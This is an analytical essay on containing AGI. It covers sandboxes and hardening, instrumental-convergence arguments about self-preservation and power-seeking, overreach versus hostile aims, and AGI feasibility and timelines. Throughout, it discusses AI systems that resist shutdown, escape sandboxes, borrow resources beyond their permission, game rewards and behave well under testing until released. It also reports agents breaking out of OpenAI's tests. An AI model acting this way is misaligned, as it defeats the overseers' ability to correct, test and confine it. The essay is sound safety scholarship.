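In one example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a secret message between two people. At first AIvan can only look for stored keys, so the defenders move the keys offline. As its abilities grow, eventually to the point of inventing new physics, the defenders add shielding and stronger codes. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, an encrypted five-letter word could be any five-letter word with equal probability, so even a superintelligence could not work out which one was sent. AIvan could still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, so the defenders would split the secret among several people.

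The one-time pad protects only messages, and most of what people need to protect is something else. A power station has to accept instructions from its operators, and a laboratory has to accept orders from customers, so an attacker could impersonate an operator or a customer. A sandbox has one boundary to guard, while the outside world has an enormous number, many of which belong to organisations with little money for security and no particular interest in AI.

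Hardening has a large advantage over a sandbox because it does not depend on the developer. It offers some protection against a stolen AGI, or one that a careless company never tried to confine. It could also reduce the harm after an escape, which would weaken the last premise of the containment argument. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise about an attack by AI systems prioritized having more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis.

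They had good reason to want these early. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a hostile AI that has already spread around the world. Disrupting the internet would interrupt essential services and probably still miss some copies, because the network has many alternative routes. Specialised AI programs to hunt down the copies are speculative, and their makers might lose control of them too.

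## The condition that the AGI is misaligned

These defences are worthwhile only if an AGI might do something its developers would reject. A spreadsheet program doesn't try to leave its computer, so people who expect that an AGI might try need to explain why it would. Their main explanation starts with goals that have nothing to do with escaping.

### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot can't play chess while it is off, and more computing power would help it play better, so staying on and taking computing power both serve its goal, even if it doesn't dislike anybody or enjoy being on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016)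 reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, although some adults in his audiences had stood up screaming.

Omohundro also considered using operating-system barriers to stop a system from rewriting its own code. He predicted that the system would treat the barriers as "problems to solve" if rewriting its code would serve its goals. The same reasoning would apply to a sandbox.

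Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the example into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal the system pursues for its own sake. A brilliant system might therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources.

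Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word sounded too much like a human urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also noted that software can copy itself, so it might care little about any particular copy. A confined AGI like this might accept being shut down once a copy had escaped.

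### Survival without an instinct

In their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejected the idea that machines would want to survive or dominate. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems did not evolve that way, they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

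Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. He too warns against reading human motives into machines, and he agrees that intelligence doesn't supply goals. But he expects a machine's reason to survive to come from the goal people give it. Stuart Russell made the same argument to LeCun in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot that has no survival instinct and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, its best plan includes pressing the button.

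LeCun answered that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a task that really ends, but the robot could still harm anyone who gets in its way before then. Some tasks also have less definite endings than they seem to. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability that it succeeded. But this continues only if the agent doesn't mind using the resources, so even a small penalty for using them would eventually stop it.

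Omohundro and LeCun disagree less than they seem to. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which implies that designers might counteract them. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a finished language model. The remaining dispute is over how hard it is to build a capable system without these tendencies.

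People who accept the instrumental argument sometimes still describe self-preservation as an instinct. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses a talk in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from a chatbot's behaviour that such systems "want to survive like we do". The testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had spelled out how it might copy itself to a new server. When the magazine's writer asked about this, Hinton instead gave the instrumental argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The test supports that argument only for an agent with one overriding goal.

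### Worth having and worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that because something would be useful to agents, they will probably pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, an AGI in a sandbox might find freedom useful but not think an escape attempt is worth the risk.

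Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires. If instrumental convergence is true, most draws should make it rational for her to seek survival, resources and so on. He finds only three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her desires as they are, and to make choices that allow more choices later. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the second of these, arguing that an agent that drops a goal has not thereby failed to pursue a goal it still has.)

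One of Gallow's examples shows the bias towards later choices. Every day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she prefers a later prize to the first one and should wait. This bias differs from a bias towards survival, because it can favour a round of Russian roulette over a safe option if surviving the round lets her play on and the safe option ends the game.

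A sandbox also limits later choices, so Gallow's result gives some support to the worry about escape, but the support is weak because a failed attempt may leave the system with no choices at all. Gallow concludes that the biases don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. If one option lets a rational agent do everything another does and more, the agent has no reason to prefer the narrower one, whatever its goals. But many options offer different kinds of power, and which kind is worth more depends on the agent's goals.

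Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, because that guarantees success, while the other option would succeed only 11 times in 12. An agent that wants just one outcome should raise its chance to 3 in 12, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it to only 1 in 9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

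Tarsney finds the instrumental convergence thesis more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent achieve almost anything, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless doing so had serious drawbacks or they already expected to do very well without it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world where many agents hold power and seeking more is risky. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the related point that an AI which might lose a conflict with humanity has less reason to start one and more reason to cooperate.

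A misaligned AGI's motive to escape may grow along with its ability to do so. An AGI of roughly human ability could expect people to hunt it down if it escaped, so it might do better by cooperating. A superintelligence that expected to overcome any effort to stop it would have less reason to cooperate.

### From wanting power to causing a catastrophe

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this comparison to show how much the catastrophic version of the argument requires. Power must be useful to AI agents, they must be likely to pursue it, and they must pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's honest citizen is stopped by caring about other things, including other people, unlike Gallow's reluctant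 billionaire, who is put off by the downsides for himself.

Defenders of the argument have tried to prove some of this mathematically. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. It covers every way of shuffling one set of rewards among the states. In most shuffles, the agent's best plan avoids shutdown, because shutdown is a single state it can never leave. For example, if the agent could settle permanently in any of ten states and only one is shutdown, the highest reward falls on shutdown in a tenth of the shuffles.

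Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which he replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With 90 of these states and nine others, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in about 91% of shuffles of the rewards, so the theorem would predict that most agents end up there and stay. If that prediction were right, developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then counting states was already a poor way to predict behaviour.

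Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much from shuffled rewards about a system that people have trained. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only a few to help her, but most passers-by aren't dangerous, because their values were shaped by their upbringing and not picked at random. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more worried about AI than Thorstad, grant that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without destroying its competitors.

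Training steers a system toward the intended goals, but imprecisely. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that advanced systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, since even one that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would technically count as misaligned. But he sees no good evidence that ordinary training errors grow into a willingness to sacrifice humanity.

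As an illustration, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Russell had suggested that such a system might give everyone tumours to run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider this and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a long task, since a model that can explain a rule may still break it.

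### Hostile aims and overreach

"Misaligned" covers two problems, hostile aims and overreach. A system has hostile aims if it wants something that conflicts with what its keepers want and is prepared to act against them to get it. A system overreaches if it exceeds its keepers' limits while trying to do the job they gave it.

The evidence for overreach is much better. Many systems have found ways to score well on a task without doing what their designers intended. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of this kind of behaviour in many systems, but no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking. The paper attributes the absence to the systems' limited sophistication. This may be right, but the absence would also be expected if the theory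 were wrong, and more capable systems are not yet available to examine.

An AGI that does not want freedom for its own sake can still escape by overreaching on a task. Suppose it has to finish an analysis by Monday and finds that the sandbox has too little memory. It breaks into an outside server, uses the memory there, delivers an excellent report and stops. The keepers authorised only the report, so the AGI has escaped. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 look more like this than like an AGI seeking freedom, because they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test worked.

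But overreach doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. The borrowed memory might cost someone a few thousand dollars, and the AGI has no further use for the server after Monday. Overreach becomes disastrous only when combined with something else, such as a task with no natural end, a very dangerous shortcut, or enough power that one mistake does enormous damage. Russell's cancer researcher has both a dangerous shortcut and enormous power, so its overreach would be catastrophic even without any hostility.

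A system that begins by overreaching can also end up working against its keepers. If they notice on Sunday that it has stolen memory and try to stop the analysis, they become an obstacle to it, like the person near Russell's coffee robot. The AGI's response depends on how much it cares about finishing compared with everything else, including its keepers' instructions to stop.

In the five-premise argument, evidence of overreach supports the premise that the AGI is misaligned and suggests that an escape is more likely, but it gives less support to the premise that great harm follows. Examples of overreach do not establish hostile aims, so it is a mistake to reason about the consequences as though they did. It is also a mistake to assume that an AGI without hostile aims would not try to escape.

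### Why uncertain developers use a sandbox

In *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, Pittman and Soboleski (2018) object that containment research presupposes a world where "AGI pits itself against all else", and that the proposed controls assume AGI will intentionally harm people. If they are right, the research assumes one of the most doubtful parts of the argument.

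The description fits some of the literature. Christiano stipulated that his genie hates humanity. But planning for a hostile AGI doesn't require believing that most AGIs would be hostile, just as designing a lock doesn't require believing that most passers-by are burglars. Other work on containment doesn't assume hostility even as a worst case. The Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues described only pursues a high score. Pittman himself gives a more modest rationale in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018), which argues that containment is needed because AGI "could" act against human interests, and the case for a sandbox requires only that possibility.

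A sandbox makes most sense when developers don't know whether their AGI is aligned. If they knew it was safe, they would not need to confine it, except perhaps to prevent theft. They should not run an AGI they know is misaligned, because leaving it off avoids the risk entirely. A researcher might still want to study a misaligned system, but a weaker one would usually be a better choice.

Quarantine works in a similar way. Doctors isolate travellers who may have caught a disease, send home those they know to be healthy and treat those they know to be ill. If the disease is serious enough, even a small chance that a traveller is infected can justify a week of isolation. For the same reason, someone who thinks Thorstad is probably right about power-seeking can still support putting the first AGI in a sandbox.

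Uncertainty about whether an AGI is misaligned is a reason to prefer a sandbox to immediate release, but it isn't necessarily a reason to run the system. Confining the AGI first reduces the danger if its developers would have released it anyway. But trust in the sandbox may also lead developers to run an AGI they would otherwise have left off, which makes an escape possible.

### The decision to release

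Quarantine can end after a fixed number of days because most infections become apparent in that time. Unlike a virus, an AGI might know that it is being contained, and if it had hostile aims, its best plan could be to behave well until it was released.

Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. While it depends on people, cooperating with them may be the best way to do that. If it later becomes able to get more digits by destroying them, its behaviour will change at once, although its goal has stayed the same. Its earlier cooperation was real, but it was evidence more of the system's situation than of its values.

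How much developers can learn from a passed test depends heavily on whether the AGI can recognise the test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that their AGI has hostile aims. An aligned AGI would always pass their tests, and a hostile one that didn't recognise them would pass 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance of hostile aims falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If a hostile AGI could usually recognise the tests and passed 90% of the time, the chance would fall only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%, so the developers would learn almost nothing from a pass. In either case, a failed test would show that the AGI was hostile, given the assumption that an aligned one always passes.

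Tests are better at finding overreach than hostile aims. A system that breaks rules to finish its work has no long-term plan to protect, so it will probably break them in the sandbox if the work there is similar. It may still behave better when it notices that someone is checking. Weeks of good behaviour on realistic tasks are therefore decent evidence against overreach but much weaker evidence against hostile aims.

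Current models already make this harder because they can sometimes detect evaluations. Their developers can therefore conclude less from a good score, though this ability doesn't show that the models have hostile aims.

Developers could rely less on testing if they were confident that training had given a system the right aims. Thorstad expects training errors to become narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and are trained on a wider range of situations. Training a system on its own release tests would not provide the same assurance, because the system might learn only how to pass them.

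Training may still fail to carry over to new environments. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in other environments. He points out that many such examples depend on very simple systems. But leaving a sandbox is a very large change of context, and nobody can train a system in situations where it has real power over the world without giving it some of that power.

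Expert opinion about alignment remains unsettled. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spent several years warning that superintelligent systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). Tarsney, who defends part of the case that AI agents would seek power, says it is unclear whether reliably aligning them will be hard.

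Developers who remain uncertain can release an AGI in stages, starting with a few customers and no access to money or infrastructure, and extending its access as it does well. They would catch much of the overreach while the damage was still small. But a system with hostile aims might behave well at every stage until it had enough access to succeed, so developers would want evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as an examination of its internal workings, before giving it access they could not take back.

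## The condition that AGI gets built

Developers can release an AGI in stages only if they have one. Some people think AGI is impossible. Others think it is too far off to worry about yet, or expect advanced AI to consist of many limited tools rather than a single independent agent. A few researchers say that AGI already exists. All of these views bear on the worry about containment, but some reduce it much less than people suppose.

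### Escaping without understanding

Searle's objection to machine minds removes almost none of the worry about containment. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering notes in Chinese. By matching the shapes of the characters, the person sends out replies that Chinese speakers find fluent, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program could likewise give all the right answers and understand nothing. But one of the person's replies could still persuade a passer-by to unlock the room, even though nobody inside knew what it meant.

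In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) disagrees with Searle about minds but sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Penrose's argument would remove more of the worry if it were correct, because it concerns what computers can do. It starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that for any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, there are true statements the system cannot prove. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their insight cannot come from following an algorithm. He suspects this insight depends on quantum processes in the brain that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

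Chalmers replies that an AGI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains exploit unusual physical processes, engineers could in principle build something else that exploits them. That might take a very long time, so Penrose could still be right that AGI is not coming soon. But the abilities an escape requires are very different from mathematical insight in his sense. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that whatever computers lack has not stopped them from doing very difficult mathematics, and it is hard to see why it would stop them from finding a flaw in an operating system. The proof doesn't refute Penrose, since a computer could prove many hard theorems and still miss some truths that people can see.

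### Modelling the brain

Saba (2022) reviewed Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer its critics. They are materialists, so they don't claim the mind contains anything non-physical.

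Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if people, or their learning methods, can obtain a good enough mathematical model of it. They think this is possible for "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A mechanical watch is a logic system, even though it has many parts. They think it is impossible for complex systems, which evolve, depend on their context and have no stable set of possible states. The brain is a complex system, so they conclude that nobody will ever have an adequate model of it, however fast computers become.

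They illustrate part of the difficulty with a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, or 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost every player eventually loses nearly everything, while a few win enough to keep the average rising. Processes like this are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many cases differs from what happens to a single case over time.

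Machine learning also relies on averages. Developers adjust a model until its average error on the training examples is small. They can count on the error staying small only if new examples come from the same distribution, which roughly means that the same kinds of cases turn up as often as they did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represents, so a small training error never guarantees that the model will work in the world.

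This is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean the model will fail. A doctor who moves to a country with unfamiliar diseases has no guarantee either, and may still do well. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must therefore accept that at least one kind of physical system has it. They reply that engineers could not simulate such a system, because doing so would require specifying the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles.

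Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, doubts that such a detailed copy is necessary, because an AGI could do what people do in a different way. He adds that it doesn't have to be perfect. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable. He would instead compare how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have. He also objects that the book shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, which leaves open whether someone will find a better kind of model.

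Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about test scores. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems from a popular test, all of which a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing. They also predict that machines will not cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. The Riemann proof counts against this prediction, because nobody had written a proof for Claude to memorise. They could reply that mathematics is an unusually orderly subject.

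But computers are orderly too, so Landgrebe and Smith's argument offers limited reassurance about containment. Engineers write a sandbox's software as explicit rules, which makes it much closer to a watch than to a brain. A machine might find a way through it without being able to follow an ordinary conversation. The argument bears more directly on persuasion, because Landgrebe and Smith single out dialogue as something machines cannot master. But a system may not need to master dialogue to persuade a gatekeeper, since the AI models that beat champion debaters at changing people's minds did so with an imperfect grasp of it.

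### Dr. Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved mathematically that no one could feasibly use machine learning to find a program that matches human thought. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program could exist in principle.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless records of how people behave in different situations and can freely use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia must find a program of limited size that chooses a behaviour people might show in a given situation, and does so noticeably more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If some problems in NP have no fast solution, as most computer scientists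 believe, then no method can solve every case of Dr. Ingenia's problem in a reasonable time. Real engineers have worse data and should do no better. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's flaw is its assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data source a computer could sample quickly, including sources that use cryptography to hide every pattern. Human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. For example, people playing chess mostly follow the rules. Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also imply that computers cannot feasibly learn to sort photographs into bright and dark ones, which is plainly false.

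The same distinction applies to exam timetabling. No known method quickly solves every possible timetabling problem, but schools still produce timetables every year because their own problems are seldom among the hardest. To rule out AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning from people is one of the hard cases, which would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour. The theorem about harm filters has a similar limitation.

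Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails to rule out AGI, not that AGI is possible. Even a repaired proof would cover only programs that learn to behave like people from records of human behaviour. A system could instead learn to break into computers by trial and error, without resembling a person, because the computer's response shows whether each attempt worked.

### How far off AGI is

People who accept that AGI is possible still disagree widely about when it will arrive, partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, predicted when most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists. The median forecast in each group was an 80% chance that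 this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects "minimal AGI" much sooner and has put the chance of having it by 2028 at 50%. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

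| Milestone | What the system must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
| Full AGI (Legg) | Everything human cognition can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

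Someone could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and the survey's version decades later without contradicting themselves. But the different definitions don't explain the whole disagreement, because full AGI is also a very demanding standard, and Legg expects it within a few years of minimal AGI.

The survey's dates are also less certain than they may sound. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming that it comes before 2100. Multiplying this by their 80% chance that it comes at all gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, which is still substantial. Forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the well-known AGI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

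Some evidence suggests that the survey's panel was too cautious about the near future. Its median forecasts for the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. This is only one measure, and progress on software tasks may not carry over to every occupation.

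The survey's definition also covers only commercially available systems, so an AGI that its developers kept in a sandbox would not count, however capable it was. The most dangerous period for containment could therefore begin and end before any system met the definition.

A later date for AGI mainly gives people more time to prepare. Unless they use that time, escape is no less likely once an AGI exists. Preparing too early can waste effort, since nobody knows exactly what kind of machine a future sandbox will have to hold. But some early work stays useful. For example, people who design sandboxes for AI still have to think about the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973.

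### Tools and services

If Drexler's forecast of AI services came true, it would change the containment problem more than a delay in building AGI would. Separate services for translating documents, designing chips, writing software and so on might together do most intellectual work, although none of them would have any aim beyond its current task. Operators could confine each service separately and give it only what its task requires. A translation service, for example, needs no internet connection or memory of earlier documents.

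This would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't make every service safe. A service that finds software flaws would be dangerous if attackers used it, and a service can overreach even on a single task. People might also join the services together. A customer booking a holiday doesn't want to pass messages between separate search, payment and calendar services, so someone will sell a program that does it all. Developers already sell AI agents for such work, which counts against the forecast, although they could still choose to build more limited systems.

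The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to remain a tool that people control. They also expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. Slow adoption would limit how much power people deliberately give to AI systems, but it would do less to limit an escaped system, which could use a hospital's computers even if the hospital had never bought the system.

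Their forecast also can't replace containment, because it partly depends on containment. AI remains a tool that people control only if the limits on what it can reach work.

### AGI that already exists

In a *Nature* commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They take general intelligence to mean strong performance across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Erika Johnson reports in an article for the University of California San Diego that they look for evidence at three increasingly demanding levels: adequate conversation, expert work such as solving PhD-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and point out that few humans reach the third.

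Several critics object that good results can come from the wrong kind of process. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves "as if" it knows the law. But he makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't. A program that breaks through a sandbox is code, so his distinction gives little reassurance about containment.

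Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that the commentary confuses test scores with the flexibility that "AGI" originally meant. Some of their evidence has become less convincing. They played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, partly because some of those problems were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. They also argued that language models lacked persistent goals and relied on people to set up and correct their work.

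The two sides agree about more than the titles suggest. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Daily Nous, the *Nature* paper accepts that current language models do not form independent goals. It compares these models to the Oracle at Delphi, which it treats as giving accurate answers only when asked. The paper holds that such a system can be generally intelligent, whereas Quattrociocchi and colleagues think AGI requires goals of its own. This part of the dispute is therefore about how to define AGI.

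If the *Nature* paper is right, AGI has already been built. That the world has not ended doesn't show that the containment worry was exaggerated, because the AGI the paper describes answers and acts only when people prompt it. It might still overreach, but its existence is little evidence of what would happen with an AGI that had hostile aims and much greater abilities. People who worry about containment, in turn, cannot use the paper's generous definition to show that AGI exists and then assume it has every power associated with superintelligence.

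### Reasoning without knowing

Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people are steadily getting better at simulating biological machines. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He admits that both arguments can be resisted. Evolution might have needed enormous luck, for instance. He also admits that AI pioneers have a long record of failed optimistic predictions. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

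He concludes only that AGI will exist "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest in building AGI, and deliberate prevention. An obstacle that kept people from ever having the ability would not count. If it did, the claim would mean only that AGI will arrive unless something stops it, which nobody could deny.

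This wording lets people disagree about one thing at a time. Penrose disputes whether people could build AGI on an ordinary computer, and evidence about brains and computers is relevant to that. Whether people will build it if they can depends on politics, money and luck, which are largely outside computer science. Someone can be almost certain that AGI is possible and still doubt that anyone will build it.

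Someone who is 90% convinced by Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible still has to allow for the chance that they are wrong, in which case anyone who relied on impossibility alone for protection would have none. A 10% chance that AGI is possible would be ample reason to pay a few engineers to improve sandboxes, though it would not justify every precaution regardless of cost. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion could reasonably ignore the subject.

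### The ability to escape

If nobody ever builds AGI, the claim that no sandbox could hold one will have nothing to apply to, but it won't be refuted. A warning that a vase will break if it falls off the roof is not proved wrong when the owner keeps the vase indoors. The warning may even be why the owner did so, and a warning about AGI could likewise be a reason not to build it. But the absence of AGI wouldn't confirm the claim either. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so "if AGI is built, no sandbox will hold it" would be true, but so would "if AGI is built, every sandbox will hold it."

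The arrival of AGI is the wrong thing for sandbox planners to watch for, because a program can escape without being an AGI. The Stuxnet worm, for example, crossed an air gap with no general intelligence. It is also possible that an AGI with the abilities of a good accountant might do most kinds of office work and still have no way off a disconnected computer.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how to judge performance on them, and the resources available. A system might count as an AGI on one list of tasks and not on a slightly different one. Whether a system can escape likewise depends on the sandbox and the people guarding it, but this is less of a problem because developers can describe their own sandbox precisely.

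Chalmers suggests avoiding arguments about intelligence by considering specific abilities and asking whether they increase together. For containment, the relevant abilities include finding flaws in software, persuading people and recognising a test. Developers already measure some of these. A system could be superhuman at one of them but very bad at planning a kitchen or teaching a class. It would fail most definitions of AGI and still be very hard to confine. A company that waited for AGI before taking containment seriously could easily start too late.

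The building condition is therefore more useful if restated as developers building a system that can escape the confinement they are likely to give it. This had already happened with one sandbox by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their tests. The condition is harder to meet with a stronger sandbox and easier with a more capable model.

General ability still affects what happens after an escape. A program that could only break out of sandboxes might be a serious nuisance, but security teams have decades of experience with computer worms. One that could also earn money, recruit helpers and improve its own software would be much harder to stop. Forecasts of AGI may therefore be a better guide to when an escape could become catastrophic than to when a system could first escape.

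## Deciding not to build what could not be contained

AGI will arrive only if people build it, and only then would containment matter. But people can ask beforehand whether they could contain AGI, and the answer affects whether they should build it. A company has less reason to hesitate if it trusts its sandbox, and a government that expects every sandbox to fail has a reason to stop the company.

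The argument against building goes like this:

1. Nobody could reliably contain an AGI.
2. Nobody could reliably align one by the time developers are able to build it.
3. A misaligned AGI that escaped would do irreversible harm.
4. Therefore, nobody should build AGI yet.

The conclusion includes the word "yet" because the argument no longer holds once somebody makes either alignment or containment reliable. A reliably aligned AGI would hardly need a sandbox, and a reliable sandbox would protect people from a misaligned AGI.

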